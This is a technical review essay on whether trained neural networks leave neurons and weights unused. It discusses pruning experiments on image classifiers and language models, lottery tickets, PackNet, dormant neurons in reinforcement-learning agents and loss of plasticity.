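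Someone who ran only deletion tests would therefore find a growing surplus in the Glorot networks but could easily miss the one in the He networks. Weight penalties, dropout and artificially varied training images changed the trends only modestly, and the learning rate and batch size had no discernible effect.

Surplus by these two measures usually grows faster than width. Casper and colleagues infer that wide networks limit their own complexity, largely at the level of individual neurons, but that claim is broader than the data support. The growth in surplus doesn't explain why wide networks do well on new images, because redundancy also grew faster than width in networks trained on random labels, where there is nothing general to learn. At standard width and above, those networks fitted at least 99% of the random labels, so the same architectures can evidently use much more of their capacity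 when the task requires it.

The researchers also tested whether surplus neurons make a network harder to interpret, as Mozer and Smolensky's hope for a simple "skeleton" implies. They generated images that strongly activated individual neurons in narrow and wide networks, then compared the images' smoothness as a rough proxy for interpretability. Neither width produced consistently smoother images across layers.

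### Pruned language models

For language models, it matters a great deal whether the pruned model gets more training and what it then has to do. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* reports some of the larger reductions. Its method records the number that goes into each neuron's activation function and the number that comes out, over many inputs. It then builds two graphs. One links neurons whose incoming numbers vary in similar ways, and the other does the same for outgoing numbers. To compare the graphs, the method looks for patterns x, which assign a number to each neuron, that make this ratio large:

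R(x) = Σ aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ bᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between neurons i and j before the activation function, and bᵢⱼ is its strength afterwards. If there are only two neurons and the strength of their link falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the ratio is 9, so the activation function has removed most of their similarity. Neurons that contribute little to the patterns with the highest ratios get low scores. The method deletes these neurons in rounds, recalculates the scores after each round and retrains the network once at the end.

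The score doesn't depend on a neuron's outgoing weights, so even a switched-off neuron could score highly. The score still gives some information about how much deleting neurons hurts accuracy. In a small digit classifier without retraining, deleting groups of high-scoring neurons lowered accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than deleting low-scoring groups, a small but statistically clear difference.

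The language-model results all include retraining. Two models had to label the sentiment of short sentences as positive or negative:

| Model | Neurons and attention units removed | Parameters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.7% | 16.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 42.2% | 37.0% | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6% | 52.9% | 93.0% | 87.7% |
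| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.7% | 13.6% | 91.9% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.6% | 43.5% | 91.9% | 82.3% |

TinyLlama still classified the sentiment of almost 88% of sentences correctly after losing more than half its parameters. But there were only two possible answers, and the pruned models were trained for three more passes through the examples for this same task. The test didn't measure whether the smaller model could still write an ordinary paragraph or recall a fact. More than half of TinyLlama's parameters may be dispensable for classifying sentiment, but that doesn't show they were unused.

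Extra training also makes the results for small networks harder to interpret. A digit classifier lost 53% of its parameters, yet its accuracy rose from 93.3% to 94.1%. The original had trained for only one pass through the data, and the pruned version then trained for another. Since networks of this type can reach about 99%, the second pass may well account for the improvement.

Results without retraining are easier to connect to the original network. Behera and colleagues removed hidden neurons from OPT-2.7B and corrected only the biases. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so their perplexity figures convert to a loss increase of 0.06 nats with 20% of the hidden neurons removed, 0.22 with 30% and 0.42 with 40%. Removing the second fifth of the neurons therefore increased the loss about six times as much as removing the first. Some of the model's neurons could be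 removed with little increase in loss, but far fewer than the sentiment results might suggest.

### Large and small weights

Many pruning methods remove individual weights rather than neurons, starting with the smallest. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that the smallest weights matter least. Despite the title, they studied individual weights, not whole neurons. They used image classifiers of three sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet (100 classes).

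Chen and colleagues first set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. Only about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of this ranking were also among the largest tenth by size. Chance would give about 10%, so a weight's size only weakly predicts its effect. The measurement is crude, because with 6,000 test images the smallest detectable change in accuracy is one image, or 0.017 percentage points, and removing a single weight from a large network will rarely change even one label. They acknowledge that these effects are close to noise in their larger networks.

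Next, they divided the weights into ten groups by size and added the same small amount to every weight in one group at a time. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| Network and data | Largest 10% of weights | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-18, Mini-ImageNet | 32.9 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
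| ResNet-50, Mini-ImageNet | 36.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 |

The smallest weights were more sensitive than a random group in only one of these four cases. When the researchers subtracted an amount instead, ResNet-18's score on Mini-ImageNet fell by 21.37 points for each of three groups of fairly small weights, and by 15.69 points for the largest weights. The three identical figures are hard to interpret without an estimate of their variance. Chen and colleagues call the evidence on small weights suggestive, which seems right.

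Changing a weight is also different from deleting it. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights of 0.001, and every input to it is 1. Deleting all the weights lowers its total input by 1, but adding 0.04 to each raises the total by 40. A large loss of accuracy from this increase would show that the weights are constrained to stay small, but not that their present values contribute much to the network's accuracy.

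In the third experiment, they deleted one group at a time and retrained the rest for 20 passes. The networks recovered from the loss of any group except the largest 10%. Within that group, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The size of the damage is unclear, because the abstract puts it at 10–20% below the baseline, but the detailed results describe ResNets falling to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. The experiment also doesn't show whether a network could recover from losing the other nine groups together.

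### Do well-trained language models leave parameters unused?

Researchers disagree about how much of a trained network can be deleted. Some think a bigger network mainly gives training more places to look for a good solution. The solution may be fairly simple, in which case trained networks should be highly compressible, and larger ones more so. Maddox and colleagues' results fit this view, because their measure of effective parameter count fell as image classifiers became wider.

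Others doubt that most of a well-trained language model can be removed without a clear loss of quality. They argue that models that survive heavy pruning were either trained badly, and so never used most of their capacity, or tested too leniently. They also argue that training favours using spare capacity, because a model that has found an efficient way to predict one kind of text can always lower its loss by learning something else. When it runs out of general patterns, it can use any free parameters to memorise particular facts and phrases.

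Maddox and colleagues' count is weaker evidence for the first side than it looks. They calculated only about 100 of the largest curvatures for each network, although the networks had between 100,000 and 1.6 million parameters, and judged that the rest would contribute little. No term in MacKay's formula can exceed 1, so 100 terms total at most 100. But suppose the prior strength α is 1 and a million other directions each have a curvature of 0.001. Each would add only about 0.001 to the count, but together they would add about 999. The effect of the omitted directions therefore depends on how many there are and how quickly their curvatures shrink, as well as on how small each one is.

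Poor training explains some of the evidence but not all of it. The digit classifier that improved after pruning had clearly not finished learning. In the Pythia models, the number of values needed to round the weights without much damage rose through most of training, as one would expect if undertrained models are easier to compress. But Casper and colleagues found the same growth in surplus neurons no matter how long they continued training after convergence. Their networks were image classifiers with a fixed set of labels, which offers far less to learn than internet text, so additional neurons may have had no use.

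The complaint about low standards is easier to confirm. Letting up to 20% of labels change is a loose standard, and a two-way sentiment test covers very little of what a language model can do.

*Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* gives direct evidence that extra parameters are used for memorisation. It describes an experiment with hundreds of small language models, from 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Some trained on strings of 64 random tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from. If each token is equally likely to be any of 1,024, a string takes 640 bits to write down. If a trained model's predictions let someone write it in 40 bits, the model must have memorised 600 bits of it. For ordinary text, the researchers compared each model's predictions with those of a better-performing model, so that predictable grammar and common knowledge wouldn't count as memorised. Models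 with more parameters memorised more bits.

*Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show* examines a second result, this one from models that people actually use. A researcher named Li tried to estimate the size of language models from how well they recall facts that are hard to work out from anything else. Across 89 open models, recall rose strongly with the number of parameters. Newer open models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size. According to the review, the result is broadly sound, though Li overstates its strength.

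If models had many unused parameters, one might expect better training to fit more facts into a model of the same size, but on this test it apparently hasn't. Larger models usually also train on more text with bigger budgets, though, so the number of parameters may not be the only cause. Neither result shows that *every* parameter is in use, because a model could memorise in proportion to its size while leaving a constant share of its parameters idle.

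The first side can also reply that unused capacity may be spread across the whole network in combinations of weights, so that deleting individual weights or neurons damages the used part too. The free directions that cut across neurons show that this is possible. But such capacity would be unconstrained rather than idle, and failing to prune neurons would not be evidence against it. The way to look for it is to change the weights along directions of low curvature. Maddox and colleagues did this in image classifiers with little effect on the predictions, but their result doesn't establish what would happen to rarely used facts in a language model.

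On balance, the second side seems closer to the truth for large language models trained on a lot of text. The evidence is stronger against the idea that most of their parameters do nothing than against the idea that a modest share do nothing.

### One input in 10,000

Memorised facts pose a particular problem for deletion tests, because most of them matter only rarely. Suppose a language model relies on a certain neuron for 1 token in 10,000. There, deleting the neuron raises the loss by 5 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 148. If that probability was 0.9, it falls to 0.006. Everywhere else, the deletion changes nothing. The average loss rises by

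5/10,000 = 0.0005 nats

Removing this neuron from a model with a perplexity of 12.47 would raise the perplexity to about 12.476. The neuron would count as removable under almost any tolerance, even though the model practically can't produce the right token without it.

A small test set may not contain a relevant case at all. The following figures assume that the tokens are independent draws.

| Tokens tested | Expected number that rely on the neuron | Chance of none |
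| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If deleting a neuron causes no damage on any of n tested tokens, the investigator can conclude with 95% confidence that the neuron matters on fewer than about 3/n of all tokens. For 30,000 tokens, this limit is about 1 in 10,000. The damage on those tokens could still be severe.

The small increases in loss add up if different neurons serve different rare tokens. Deleting 100 neurons like this one would raise the average loss by 0.05 nats and ruin the predictions for 1% of tokens. Deleting 1,000 would raise the loss by 0.5 nats and ruin the predictions for 10% of tokens.

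The same average increase in loss can also come from different kinds of damage. When Behera and colleagues removed 20% of OPT-2.7B's hidden neurons, the average loss rose by 0.06 nats. Every token could have become slightly harder to predict, with a probability of 0.50 falling to 0.47. Or the loss could have risen by 5 nats on 1.2% of tokens and stayed the same on the rest. Perplexity alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and in the second, the removed neurons were essential for predicting the affected tokens.

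Accuracy has the same weakness. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 1,000 test images each, so cats and dogs together make up 20% of the test set. Under Casper and colleagues' 20% tolerance, a set of neurons could count as removable even if deleting it made the network mislabel every cat and dog, as long as the other labels stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the measure would not have detected it.

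Pruning can cause damage that shows up on harder tasks but not on easier ones. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* also pruned BERT-base, an older language model, separately for six tasks, each time removing about 40% of the neurons and attention heads and then retraining the model. Scores on five tasks changed by between −2.8 and +0.8 points. On the sixth, judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the score fell from 0.559 to 0.396.

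That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the grammar task is scored with a correlation, on which guessing scores 0 rather than 50%. If acceptable and unacceptable sentences were equally common and the model made both kinds of error equally often, accuracy would have fallen from about 78% to 70%. That eight-point drop is still much larger than the losses on the other tasks. Someone who had tested only question answering or paraphrases would have concluded that BERT could lose 40% of these parts with almost no loss in performance.

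A better deletion test would report how the damage is distributed as well as its average. For example, it could report the loss on the worst-affected 1 in 10,000 tokens, or separate results for each class and subject. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since testing every neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 tokens means testing 14,336 × 30,000, or about 430 million, combinations of neuron and token.

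Zero deletion of a ReLU neuron can't change anything on an input for which its activation is already 0, so an investigator can record the activations once and test each neuron only where it is active. If a neuron is active on 1 token in 1,000, this cuts the work for that neuron by a factor of 1,000. Many current language models use smoother activation functions that are seldom exactly 0. In these models, the investigator can start with the tokens on which a neuron's activation is furthest from the replacement value, but a small change in activation doesn't guarantee a small effect.

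## Neurons that can be deleted after training but matter for learning

The deletion tests described so far examine a network after training. They don't show whether the network needed its removable neurons while it was learning, or whether those neurons are spare, meaning that further training could give them new functions without harming the network's existing ones.

### Training first or pruning first

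One can test whether a network needed certain neurons to learn by removing them before training and measuring how well the rest perform. *Train first VS prune first in neural networks*, a post in Donald Hobson's series *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show* (2022), runs this test on the network that sorts points on a spiral.

Hobson first tested removing a random half of the neurons from both hidden layers. Removing them after training often made the network misclassify a large part of the map, even with corrected biases. But when Hobson removed half the neurons before training, the smaller network learned the task well. So a trained network may depend on neurons that it could have learned the task without.

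Hobson then repeated the comparison with the neurons whose activations varied least. Removing them from the trained network did not visibly change the map. Removing the same neurons before training gave a similar but not identical map. The two networks' final weights were clearly correlated, and Hobson suggests that the remaining neurons often ended up in similar roles. Part of the correlation may simply be because both networks started from the same random weights. In the comparison with random pruning, some of those weights never changed.

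The low-variation neurons therefore seem to have been nearly unnecessary for learning this task. Hobson also infers that no small change would make them helpful, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no other task. It also compared results only by eye, on one toy problem, and Hobson had to train the full network first to choose which neurons to remove at the start.

### Lottery tickets

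Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, also used the results of training to choose which individual weights to keep. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their original random values and trained again, usually over many rounds. They hypothesized that a large untrained network contains a much smaller subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can be trained alone to match the full network's accuracy after training, in no more steps.

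In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, a ticket (a subnetwork that keeps its original starting values) with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, performed about as well as the full network. With new random starting values, the 21% ticket took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation loss and was half a percentage point less accurate.

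Most of the weights were therefore unnecessary for learning, but only if one already knew which to keep and what initial values to give them. Without that knowledge, the extra weights may help. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might happen to have good initial values, though they describe this as untested. If so, a weight could help learning as part of one of these candidate subnetworks, even if the final network doesn't need it.

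The original procedure works less well for larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried it on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The subnetwork it found reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and only 0.6 points above a random subnetwork of the same size. Subnetworks could reach full accuracy when their weights were reset to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. The full network had all its weights during that early period, so weights that can be removed later may matter most near the beginning.

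This version relies even more on knowledge of the trained network. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025) notes that finding such tickets takes significantly more computation than training the full network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that tickets approximate the directions in which the fully trained weight matrices act most strongly. The choice of weights thus seems to give the starting network information about the trained one.

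### Pruned language models and new ones

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, asked whether a small language model benefits from having been part of a larger one. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by about half and trained the remaining network on another 50 billion. For comparison, they trained models with the same design as the pruned one from random weights. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of questions for five of the eight variants they tested.

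| Pruning method | Parts removed | Pruned model | New model, 50 billion tokens | New model, 250 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minitron-depth | Whole layers | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width | Hidden neurons and other channels | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP | Hidden neurons and other channels | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | Two of every four weights | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
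| Wanda, unstructured | Individual weights | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

The pruned models did better than new models trained on 50 billion tokens, but the larger model they were cut from had already trained on 200 billion. When the new models were trained on all 250 billion, they scored within two points of the pruned ones or beat them. By this measure, a model can learn about as much without ever having the deleted half.

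Xu and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that pruning keeps an advantage only when it removes small parts, such as single weights. FLAP removes whole neurons and keeps a lead of 1.4 points, while the 2:4 version of SparseGPT falls slightly behind. The differences are small, and averages over eight sets of questions could hide the loss of rare facts.

### Giving pruned weights a new task

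Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, tested directly whether a trained network has spare capacity for new tasks. They started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and pruned the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer by setting them to zero. They retrained the remaining weights to recover most of the lost accuracy, then froze them. Next, they trained the pruned weights to recognise bird species, pruned 75% of those again, and retrained and froze the rest before moving to the next task.

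Pruning 50% of the 134 million weights at the start freed about 67 million for the second task. That task kept about 17 million of them and the third kept about 13 million, which left about 37 million for a fourth.

The next table gives error rates, in percent, for the version that started with 75% pruning. The second column gives the error rates when only a new output layer learns the new task.

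| Task | New output layer only | PackNet | A separate network for each task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 28.4 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 36.8 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 56.4 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 20.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

The released weights were used for new tasks. Performance on the old task fell 2.5 points when pruning made room for the others, and did not fall further. Pruning and retraining created this spare capacity. The remaining weights had to be retrained to make up for the loss of the released ones, so the result does not show that the released weights were idle in the original network.

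Protecting the old tasks also requires a stored mask listing the weights each task may use. To classify an ImageNet photograph, the program switches off every weight added for birds, cars or flowers, so someone has to specify the task. The new tasks also use frozen weights from the earlier ones, so the network didn't learn to recognise birds with the released weights alone.

Removing whole neurons freed much less of the network for new tasks than removing individual weights. Mallya and Lazebnik tried removing filters, the neurons that apply the same weights across an image, along with neurons in the later layers. They could remove only about 30% before ImageNet accuracy suffered substantially, and 3,730 of the 4,000 they removed were in the later layers. The network then had an error of 35.7% on the bird task, barely better than with a new output layer alone. When they freed half of the individual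 weights instead, the error was 24.2%.

### Which neurons gradient descent can recruit

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on its gradient. If a neuron contributes v·s(z) to the output, with z = wx + b, its gradients are

∂L/∂v = e·s(z)  and  ∂L/∂w = e·v·s′(z)·x

Here e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and s′ is the slope of the activation function. The gradient for the bias is the gradient for w without the factor x.

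Suppose a network's output at x = 2 is 1 too low and the loss is half the squared error, so e = −1. The table shows three ReLU neurons, all removable at this input.

| Neuron | w | b | v | Activation | Gradient on v | Gradient on w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Silent | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the switched-off neuron's outgoing weight, v, from 0 to 0.2. The neuron now adds 0.4 to the output, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.6. Because v is no longer 0, the incoming weight also has a nonzero gradient, −0.6 × 0.2 × 2 = −0.24, and begins to change on the next step.

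The silent neuron doesn't change, however large the error is. Its activation is 0, so the outgoing weight v has no gradient, and the ReLU's slope is 0, so the incoming weight w and bias b have none either. If its activation is 0 on all the data, it stays silent until someone resets it or its inputs change, either because new data arrive or, in a deeper network, because earlier layers are still learning.

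Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove a general version of this result that also covers duplicate neurons. Two neurons with the same incoming and outgoing weights receive the same gradients, so ordinary gradient descent can't make them differ. In the experiments, random noise or dropout could separate them. A single step with noise 1% as large as the gradient was enough to start separating them in simple networks, but vision transformers moved only slightly from the duplicated state.

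A neuron that gradient descent can easily start using isn't necessarily spare, because using it may worsen outputs the network already gets right. For example, raising the switched-off neuron's outgoing weight to 0.2 also adds 0.2 to the output at x = 1, which may already have been correct. This is why the neuron adds 1 to the effective count even though it can be removed.

The silent neuron, neuron 3 from the first example, is harder to train but can be safer to use, because training could use it for inputs above 3 without changing the old outputs. On the old inputs alone, its weights can change without affecting the loss, so the loss gives them no gradient. If new data include x = 4, for instance, the neuron's activation there is 1, so its outgoing weight gets a gradient.

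Like the outgoing weight of the switched-off neuron, PackNet's released weights can be trained even though they are 0, because a weight of 0 between two working neurons can have a gradient. PackNet's masks prevent these changes from affecting old tasks.

A neuron can have a gradient and still not end up being used. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes adding neurons with outgoing weights of 0 to a network trained with a penalty on its number of connections. The network discarded all of them because they increased the penalty before they had learned anything useful. Starting them with random outgoing weights solved the problem but disturbed the existing network. *GradMax* (2022) instead chooses the new neurons' weights to make their gradients as large as possible while leaving the gradients of the existing weights unchanged.

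### Dormant neurons in game-playing agents

Silent neurons are common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) call a neuron dormant if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0, a dormant ReLU neuron is silent on all the data tested.

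In agents learning to play Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose throughout training. The main cause seems to be changing targets, because the agents learn partly from their own predictions, which keep changing. When Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell, but it rose when they repeatedly shuffled the labels.

Neurons that became dormant generally stayed dormant, and deleting them during training didn't affect the agents' performance, so if left alone they contributed nothing to later learning either. But when a network with many dormant neurons was trained to imitate a better agent, its performance declined, while a network with fresh random weights kept improving. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dormant neurons, because the old network's other weights had also been trained.

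A better test is to reset the neurons and let them learn again. A method called ReDo regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to 0. In the gradient table's terms, this turns a silent neuron into a switched-off one. The network's output stays the same if the neuron was completely silent, but training can now use the neuron. ReDo kept the number of dormant neurons low and improved average performance on 17 games. This is good evidence that the neurons could be useful after a reset, even though deleting them had done no harm.

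Gradient size may be a better basis than activation for choosing which neurons to reset. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses gradient size, and its agents scored higher than agents that used ReDo on four simulated control tasks, averaged over four runs.

### Silence can come from the inputs

In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) withdraws an earlier claim that the number of active neurons in an agent's network measures the complexity of the game it learned. Norton's agents learned Atari games through early layers whose random weights never changed. In Pong, they reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of the 64 neurons in the first trained layer still active, though they took far longer than ordinary agents.

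The new experiments suggest that the number depends heavily on how far the layer's inputs are from zero compared with how much they vary. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a weight of −1 and a bias of 0. If its inputs lie between 9 and 11, it is always silent. If we subtract their average, 10, the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the neuron is active for the negative ones. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that barely changes, so its pixel values resemble the inputs between 9 and 11.

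When Norton subtracted the average screen from every Pong screen, the number of active neurons rose from 3–6 to 59–63. The game was the same, so the number of active neurons cannot show how many Pong requires. The agents also learned faster, all reaching a training score of 18 within 5 million steps. On the original screens, none had reached that score in 50 million steps.

More active neurons didn't always help. In Breakout, subtracting the average screen left more neurons active but didn't clearly improve scores. With a much lower learning rate in that layer, 36 to 46 neurons stayed active instead of 9 to 26, and the agents scored lower, although the low rate may have slowed learning. Most comparisons used one run per setting. A check on whether the active neurons were the ones the agents used to play also failed in three experiments.

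*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports a similar case in MountainCar, a simulated task in which the observations barely vary when an agent acts at random. Many neurons are silent from the start. Networks for two other tasks have almost no dormant neurons.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

A network loses plasticity when earlier training makes it worse at learning something new. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied this in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

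All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, though the effects were small. The two smallest got worse after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after the seventh. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers predict that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a fixed mixture of the languages, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds, though, that gradual changes make the problem less serious.

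Dormant neurons explain at most part of this. In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the hidden neurons in one layer became dormant. But in the model with 12 million, the share of dormant neurons stopped rising after the fifth cycle, even though the model's ability to learn kept declining, and declined more than any other model's.

Dormancy is also a weaker condition here than in the Atari agents. These models use a smooth activation function, so a neuron with low activity usually still has some gradient. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured activity on Vietnamese text, which the models hadn't yet learned, so a neuron that was dormant on that text might be active on Russian. They didn't delete or reset any of the dormant neurons.

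*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) finds that the number of saturated neurons, which includes silent ReLU neurons, does not reliably account for loss of plasticity. *SingularClip* (2026) lists growing weights as another possible cause. In a network whose outputs stay the same when all the weights double, doubling them halves the gradients, so learning slows even if every neuron is active.

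### Which sense of "unused" the results support

| Parts tested | Sense supported | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-variation neurons in Hobson's network | Nearly idle, apart from a steady contribution | Hobson didn't give them new work |
| Weights outside a lottery ticket | None of the three; the network can learn without them | The choice of weights requires hindsight |
| Weights that PackNet releases | Spare | The other weights need retraining, and the program needs to know the task |
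| Dormant neurons in Atari agents | Idle, and useful for further learning after a reset | The tests don't show that the old work survives new tasks |
| Silent neurons in Norton's Pong agents | Idle on the original screens | Many become active when the inputs shift |
| Dormant neurons in language models | None yet, only low activity | The researchers didn't delete or reset them |

None of these experiments were designed to measure whether parameters were unconstrained. That would require a separate test for everything in the table except the completely silent ReLU neurons.
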